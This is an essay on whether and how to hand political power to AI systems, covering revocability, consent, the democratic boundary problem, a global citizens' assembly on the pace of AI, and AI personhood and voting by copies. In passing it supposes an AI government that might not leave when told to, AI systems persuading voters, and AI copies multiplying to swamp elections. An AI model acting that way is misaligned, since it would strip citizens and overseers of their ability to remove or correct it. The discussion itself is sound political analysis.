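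Democracies often give power to bodies that voters don't control directly. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, and Parliament put this into law the next year. The government still sets the inflation target and can overrule the Bank in extreme circumstances, and Parliament could repeal the law. Eurozone countries would find it harder to take power back from the European Central Bank, because every EU country has to agree to change the treaties that protect it.

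Britain's departure from the European Union shows what taking back a larger transfer of power involves. In 1975, 67% of British voters chose to stay in the European Community, whose laws overrode Britain's own. In 2016, 52% voted to leave its successor, the EU, and Britain left in 2020. Brussels had negotiated Britain's trade deals for more than forty years, so the government had few experienced negotiators and appointed a New Zealander as its chief trade negotiation adviser. A reader of *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* raised the same problem for AI, commenting that people must keep human institutions if they are ever to take power back, but that those institutions may waste away from disuse.

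An invented example shows how much revocability matters. Suppose a town is planning for the next fifty years and considering replacing its council with an AI government. The AI would probably make life 10 points a year better than the council would, but might make it 100 points a year worse. If the handover is permanent, the expected gain disappears once the chance of the bad outcome exceeds about 9%. If residents could recognise a bad government and remove it after five years, they would gain on average as long as that chance was below 50%.

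A town could therefore reasonably try a revocable AI government even while quite unsure about alignment, but it should demand much stronger evidence before accepting a permanent one. The calculation assumes that five years is long enough to notice the problem and that the system would leave when told to. If either assumption fails, the handover is effectively permanent, even if the law allows the town to revoke it.

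### People who never voted

Permanent transfers also bind people who were not yet born when the vote was held. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and suggested that every law should expire after 19 years, which he estimated to be about one generation. Madison replied that later generations inherit benefits as well as burdens, and that people who leave an old law in place can be taken to accept it.

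Madison's answer works for ordinary constitutions because later generations can change them. British adults under 59 in 2016 had been too young to vote in the 1975 referendum, but they could vote in the new one. His answer would not work for an irreversible handover to an AI. The nurse's grandchildren might owe their health to an AI government and be glad of it, but if objecting could change nothing, we could not infer from their silence that they accepted it.

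Even the people who did vote might not have made up their own minds. In experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Hause Lin and colleagues found that talking to an AI system moved opposition voters about ten percentage points towards the candidate it argued for. A superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive. It would help if the system that stood to gain power took no part in the campaign, but voters would still ask similar systems for advice about everything else.

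A safer procedure would be to hold two votes several years apart and publicly fund opponents of the handover in the meantime. This would catch a temporary enthusiasm, but not a gradual change in what people want from government, produced over years by the AI systems they talk to every day.

### AI 2040 and the choice of electorate

A handover to a superintelligence would probably affect the whole world, so it matters who decides. Teslo considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of handover. She asks where most of humanity consents. That question is hard to answer for any handover plan, because every obvious way of making the decision has a serious flaw.

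| Who decides | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The company that builds the system | Nobody outside the company authorised it |
| One country's voters or government | The decision binds foreigners who had no say |
| A two-thirds majority of countries | The smallest two-thirds of UN members hold only about 8% of the world's people |
| A majority in a world referendum | A 60% majority would overrule more than two billion adults, and many countries don't hold free votes |
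| Everyone, unanimously | One person could block it |

Requiring a majority of countries and a majority of people would deal with the worst of these problems. But the vote would mean little if one government already had the system and the others feared how that government would use it. Countries might then agree to share control of an AI ruler because they would otherwise have to live under one controlled by another country.

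Zhou rejects the whole exercise and writes "I do not consent". He argues that people, and even the different parts of one person's mind, have conflicting wills, so any permanent settlement will have permanent losers, who are right to resist it. The argument is persuasive against permanent settlements, though not against settlements in general, since every constitution disappoints somebody. People who lose an election can accept the result because they may win the next one, and a handover to an AI would remove that chance.

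### What people tell pollsters

Some surveys have found surprising support for giving AI political power. In 2019, IE University in Spain found that a quarter of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, it found that 51% of Europeans favoured cutting the number of national legislators and giving the freed seats to an algorithm. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% in Britain and 60% in the United States were against.

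These answers may reflect people's views of politicians more than their views of AI. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of 24 countries, a median of 77% thought representative democracy was a good system, but a median of 58% also thought well of having experts decide instead of elected officials. Many people evidently liked both, so approving of an alternative doesn't mean wanting to give up elections. In December 2026, Williams described handover itself as extremely unpopular with the general public.

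Even overwhelming support would not by itself make AI rule legitimate. Edward Cunningham and colleagues found that more than 90% of the Chinese people they surveyed in 2016 were satisfied with the central government, but those people could not choose another. Conversely, an elected government can keep its right to govern until the next election even if most voters loathe it. Satisfaction still matters because a government that people accept needs less force to stay in power.

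The European survey is also limited evidence about handover, because its question was about seats in a parliament. Voters could have taken those seats back from the algorithm by electing politicians who promised to do so.

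## Who would have to be represented?

Any vote on giving power to an AI system needs a list of eligible voters, which the vote can't produce. Suppose a town is holding a referendum on a data centre that would take water from a river that also supplies a village downstream, and the villagers ask to take part. Of the town's 20,000 voters, 12,000 want to keep the villagers out and 8,000 want to let them in. All 10,000 of the village's voters want to take part. If only the town votes on the request, 60% reject it, but if the village votes too, 60% accept it, so whoever decides who can vote on the request also decides the result.

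Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that no principle could solve it, conceding that even a flawless democratic procedure depends on "previous and inescapably undemocratic decisions" about who belongs to the community. *Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) gives Northern Ireland as an example. Unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, were a majority in Northern Ireland but a minority on the island of Ireland, so both sides could claim to be the majority. In May 1998 the British and Irish governments held separate referendums on a peace agreement on the same day, and 71% of voters in Northern Ireland and 94% in the Republic voted yes. This avoided a choice between the two electorates, but the governments had already decided to hold votes in these two places and not in England, Scotland or Wales.

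### People a decision affects and people it binds

Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* describes the two leading answers. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects and to nobody else. The all-subjected principle gives a say only to those subject to the decision, as a country's residents are subject to its laws.

The political theorist Robert Goodin defends the all-affected principle. In a chapter of *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022), he argues that it made sense to draw electorates on a map when people mostly affected their neighbours. People now affect others far away just as deeply, so the same reasoning supports giving some foreigners a vote. In 2007 he argued that nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until they know what it is, which depends on who votes and what the options are. He concluded that the electorate should include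 everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for a powerful country means nearly everybody on Earth. Dahl anticipated this implication in 1970, when he repeated a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that people in his country should vote in US elections.

A decision can affect people deeply without giving them any right to make it. In the philosopher Robert Nozick's example, a woman has four suitors, and her choice may change all their lives, but they don't get to vote on whom she marries. If people get a vote because a decision affects them, it is also unclear why their votes should be equal. A villager whose tap runs dry has more at stake than a townsman who dislikes the view. Weighting votes by stake would give whoever measures the stakes a lot of power over the result.

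The all-subjected principle gives the suitors no vote, because the woman isn't making a law for them. It would also exclude the villagers, since the town's planning rules don't apply to them. But it isn't always clear who is subject to a law. American export rules forbid foreign companies to sell China certain advanced chips made with American technology, so a factory owner in Taiwan has to obey a law made in Washington. Goodin and the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius consider several ways of defining who is subject to a law and reject them all.

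| Decision | People it affects | People it binds |
|---|---|---|
| The town approves the data centre | Residents, villagers downstream, the company's customers | Residents and the company |
| The United States or China lets a company build a superintelligence | Almost everyone | People and companies under that country's law |
| A superintelligence makes binding decisions worldwide | Everyone | Everyone |

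The two principles differ most on who should have a say in whether to build a superintelligence. The all-subjected principle gives a farmer in Nigeria no say in whether an American company may build one, although the system could ruin or kill her. The principle would entitle her to a say if the system later governed Nigeria, but by then her say might make no difference. Nozick's objection is weak here because a company that risks other people's lives isn't making a private choice like the woman's. The all-affected principle is the better guide for the decision to build, at least for people whose lives or basic freedoms are at risk.

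It doesn't follow that the farmer needs a vote in American elections. David Miller, another contributor to Bowman's collection, rejects both principles and thinks theorists should ask which boundaries would serve political equality and solidarity. A single world electorate would probably have little solidarity. A treaty could give the farmer a say through Nigeria's elected government, if the United States and China were willing to negotiate one.

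Even people who can vote in the United States, the country with the most influence over AI, may have little say in how it is governed. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place, but Austin argues that a handful of executives and officials are making the decisions in private. If so, adding foreigners to the American electorate would change little.

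### A citizens' assembly for the whole world

In *Open Democracy*, Hélène Landemore proposes putting randomly chosen assemblies at the centre of national lawmaking. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, call for a global assembly of this kind to help set the pace of AI development. Eleven days before the paper was published in September, Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had quickly agreed. Landemore and Tang think the AI race will continue anyway, because companies fear their competitors and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

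They compare the race to a stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while somebody else races is worth nothing. A country will slow down if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that all the others will. If it thinks each of five rivals is 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them will is 0.9^5, or 59%, so it races. If it trusted each rival slightly more, at 95%, the chance would be 77%, and it would slow down without being forced to.

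Landemore and Tang say this trust requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Independent evaluators with access to the companies' systems could do the verifying. But evaluators engaged by the companies and using the companies' own risk limits won't reassure a rival government. The witness would be a citizens' assembly that reflected humanity's diversity and was independent of AI companies and national governments.

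**Selection.** The 2021 Global Assembly on climate change shows how a worldwide lottery can work. Its organisers drew 100 points on a map, with densely populated places more likely to be chosen. Local groups recruited several people near each point, and a second draw picked 100 who roughly matched the makeup of the world's population. An assembly of 300 drawn this way would have just over 50 members each from India and China and about 13 from the United States. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a design that adds self-organised community assemblies around a core assembly like this, so that far more people could take part.

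**Mandate.** The assembly could judge how much risk is acceptable, even though it couldn't inspect AI models itself. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies set limits before an emergency so that officials can act quickly within them, and that assemblies review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. This division of labour is sensible. An evaluator might estimate that a new model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, but that expertise doesn't qualify them to decide whether eight billion people should accept the risk.

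In August, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed a three-stage process. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, and models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI. People would then discuss the draft with each other online. Finally, national assemblies and referendums would lead to a global assembly, ideally under the United Nations, that could approve, change or replace the draft. Governments would supply funding, official standing and a promise to act on the results.

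She concedes that the chatbot stage would have limited legitimacy, because the companies' users may not be representative and AI models tend to express a narrower range of moral views than people hold. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected this. The comparison is reassuring only if people can correct the first draft before it allows a company to build something uncontrollable.

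No court would enforce the result, but Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke against violators. Countries and companies that refused to take part could also lose diplomatic credibility and access to joint safety research, computing power and chips.

### Who authorised the assembly, and who would obey it?

The world has nearly six billion adults, so each would have about a one in 20 million chance of a seat in an assembly of 300. The rest could not choose or remove the members. In *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's latest book, Nwanevu (2026) says that Landemore's plan to replace elected politicians would "disempower you" as well as them. This criticism is weaker against the global assembly, since citizens would keep every vote they have now. The Nigerian farmer, for example, already has no vote on American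 AI policy. As Austin points out, nobody elected Altman to decide how much risk the world should accept, so the assembly would hardly be replacing people with a better claim to make that decision.

That is a good defence of an advisory assembly, but it doesn't give the members a right to bind anyone. Elected parliaments could supply some of the missing authority by voting in advance to follow the limits the assembly sets, and they could withdraw later. But many people live under governments that hold no free elections, and those governments' approval would be weak evidence of what their people had authorised.

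China is also one of the places where the assembly's independence from governments would matter most and be hardest to achieve. The organisers would need Beijing's permission to hold a lottery there. The members it picked would have to go home afterwards, so Washington might doubt that they had spoken freely. Secret voting would give them some protection, but not during the discussions. If the two main rivals don't trust the assembly as a witness, it can't do the job that Landemore and Tang designed it for.

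States and companies could also ignore it. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025: a scientific panel to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to build agreement. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to make citizen deliberation central to this work. But neither body is meant to give orders, and the United States and China can each veto any binding resolution in the Security Council.

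Landemore's penalties would fall mainly on countries the assembly has less need to persuade. Losing access to chips would frighten most governments, but the United States, one of the two countries the assembly most needs to persuade, already controls much of the supply. The human rights process she uses as an example was also slow. Governments adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, but the two main treaties that turned it into binding law did not take effect until 1976.

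Landemore and Tang's better answer is that hunters in a stag hunt don't need punishing. If each country would prefer a shared slowdown, the assembly only has to be believable. So the proposal depends heavily on how governments value winning. Suppose a country values a shared slowdown at 10, but values racing while everyone else slows down at 12 because it would gain lasting dominance. That country would race no matter how much it trusted the others. Landemore and Tang assume that a lead would be temporary and might ruin everyone, including the leader. An assembly could spread that belief, especially if its members heard the evidence in public, but it would have little power over a government that didn't share it.

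### Could an AI system be a constituent?

The all-affected principle isn't limited to humans. If an AI system can suffer or flourish, a decision to delete it affects it too. Debates about "AI rights" often combine at least three questions. The first is whether an AI system has moral status, meaning that how others treat it matters for its own sake. The second is whether it should have legal personhood, which would let it own property, make contracts and sue. The third is whether it should have the vote, which would give it power over others.

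| | Moral status | Legal personhood | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Child | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dog | Yes, on most views | No | No |
| Company | No, on most views | Yes | Rarely |
| Whanganui River, New Zealand | Disputed | Yes, since 2017 | No |

(Companies can appoint voters for local elections in a few places, including the City of London and the City of Melbourne.)

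In *Personhood for digital minds is good*, Harsimony (2026) proposes giving AI systems the right to trade and own property and making them liable for harm, but leaving votes for later. This would treat them much like companies, whether or not they have moral status. They could still gain a great deal of political power without voting, because Harsimony would allow them to lobby, as companies do, and a system that earned billions could influence laws. Harsimony admits that allowing them to lobby risks more groups seeking favours for themselves.

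Giving an AI a vote needs further justification. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, in Bowman's collection, argue that neither boundary principle rules out AI voters in general, but that an AI would have to be both an agent and a being with moral status to qualify. They are unsure whether any AI ever will. A superintelligence would presumably pass a test of political competence more easily than most humans, but competence alone wouldn't give it interests that need protecting.

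Even if an AI system has interests of its own, giving it a vote is a problem because a company could design its politics, whereas parents only influence their children's. If a company built a million voters who sincerely wanted low taxes on data centres, it would in effect gain a million votes, even though each of those voters might have a moral claim to be heard.

### Ten million copies

One person, one vote works partly because it takes a long time to produce new voters. Parents who wanted to swing an election would have to wait about 18 years for each child to reach voting age, and the child might not vote as they wished. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider digital minds with "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence". According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, such minds might be far better than humans at turning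 resources into well-being, and could greatly outnumber us because people can create them much faster than they can have children.

Suppose an electorate has 10 million humans, and one AI system gets the vote. If it makes 10 million copies of itself and each copy can vote, AI systems have a majority of one. If every system can copy itself once an hour, this takes about a day, since 24 doublings produce almost 17 million systems. In a close election where the humans split 51% to 49%, about 200,000 copies voting with the minority could reverse the result, so voting power would go to whoever could afford the computers to run them.

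Treating copies as one person with a shared vote is reasonable on the day of copying, but less so as their lives diverge. One copy might spend the next ten years running a hospital in Lagos and another designing bridges in Oslo, and they could end up with different memories, friends and interests. Identical twins begin with almost the same genes, and each gets a vote. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that applying current human norms to digital minds won't always be appropriate, and giving each person one vote is a good example of such a norm.

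| Remedy | What it would protect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copies share their original's vote | Copying adds no votes | Copies that have grown apart lose an equal say |
| A fixed bloc of votes for all AI systems | Their total power stays limited | The bloc can decide close votes, and its size is arbitrary |
| Limits on copying | The electorate grows slowly | Every country has to enforce them, and people lose the copies' work |
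| Representation without votes | Humans keep every vote | Humans can ignore the representatives |

If copies of an AI system had to share one vote, a developer could cheat by altering each copy slightly and registering it as a new original. An 18-year waiting period, like the one for humans, would stop anyone from creating new voters during a campaign, but 10 million systems built in 2030 would all become eligible to vote in 2048.

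A fixed bloc has more power than its size suggests. Suppose AI systems hold 10% of the vote and humans hold 90%. If humans favour a law by 55% to 45%, but the whole AI bloc votes against it, the law fails by 50.5% to 49.5%. Copies might also multiply to win control of the bloc, so the original problem would recur inside it. A fixed number of seats can also become unjust. In 1867 New Zealand gave Māori four seats in parliament, when their share of the population would have justified at least 14, and it kept the number at four until the 1990s.

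Limiting how many copies of an AI can be made would be the most reliable way to keep one person, one vote, but a limit strict enough to protect elections would rule out much of what makes AI useful. In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of how democracy could work among human minds that run as software, one commenter argues that if every copy gets a vote, a society must either restrict copying severely or leave most copies without votes. Denying copies the vote would be easy to defend if they were only tools, but if they were conscious, a minority would rule a much larger population that it had created to work for it.

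For now, representation without votes looks like the least risky of the four. An official could investigate claims that companies mistreat AI systems, publish the evidence and speak for the systems before a legislature. People could strengthen this representation later, whereas taking votes away from AI systems might be impossible once they were a majority. But if AI systems have strong moral claims, postponing the question would mean humans deciding for them without giving them a say. Many people similarly excluded women from voting while sincerely promising to look after their interests.

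### Future generations and animals

Countries already have some experience of representing beings who cannot choose or remove their representatives. Arrhenius suggests giving future people "guardian angels" who would vote in their interests. He finds that some versions of the all-affected principle would then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. On that view, adding enough people whose lives are barely worth living can count as an improvement. Representing future people resembles the copying problem, because today's decisions affect how many of them there will be to represent.

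Real institutions have appointed officials to speak for the unborn but have not given the unborn votes. In 2001, Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations, who could comment on bills and ask for time to examine them. Some members found this intrusive, and parliament did not replace him when his term ended in 2006. Wales has had a similar commissioner since 2016. The first, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost and its effect on the environment. She had no power to stop the road, so her influence depended on elected politicians.

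*Democracy on Mars 5* suggests that AI tools could represent animals, rivers and future generations, but acknowledges that working out their interests would involve a lot of guesswork. Animals' behavior provides some evidence of what they want. For example, researchers can measure how much a hen wants a nest by how heavy a door she will push to reach it. A system that spoke for people in 2150 would have nothing comparable to check its guesses against, so its designers' views could easily be mistaken for the views of those future people.

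The Swiss canton of Zurich used to employ a lawyer to represent animals in cruelty cases. In 2010 the lawyer, Antoine Goetschel, represented a pike that an angler had taken about ten minutes to land, but he lost the case. A few weeks later, 70% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to give every canton an animal lawyer, and Zurich then abolished the post.
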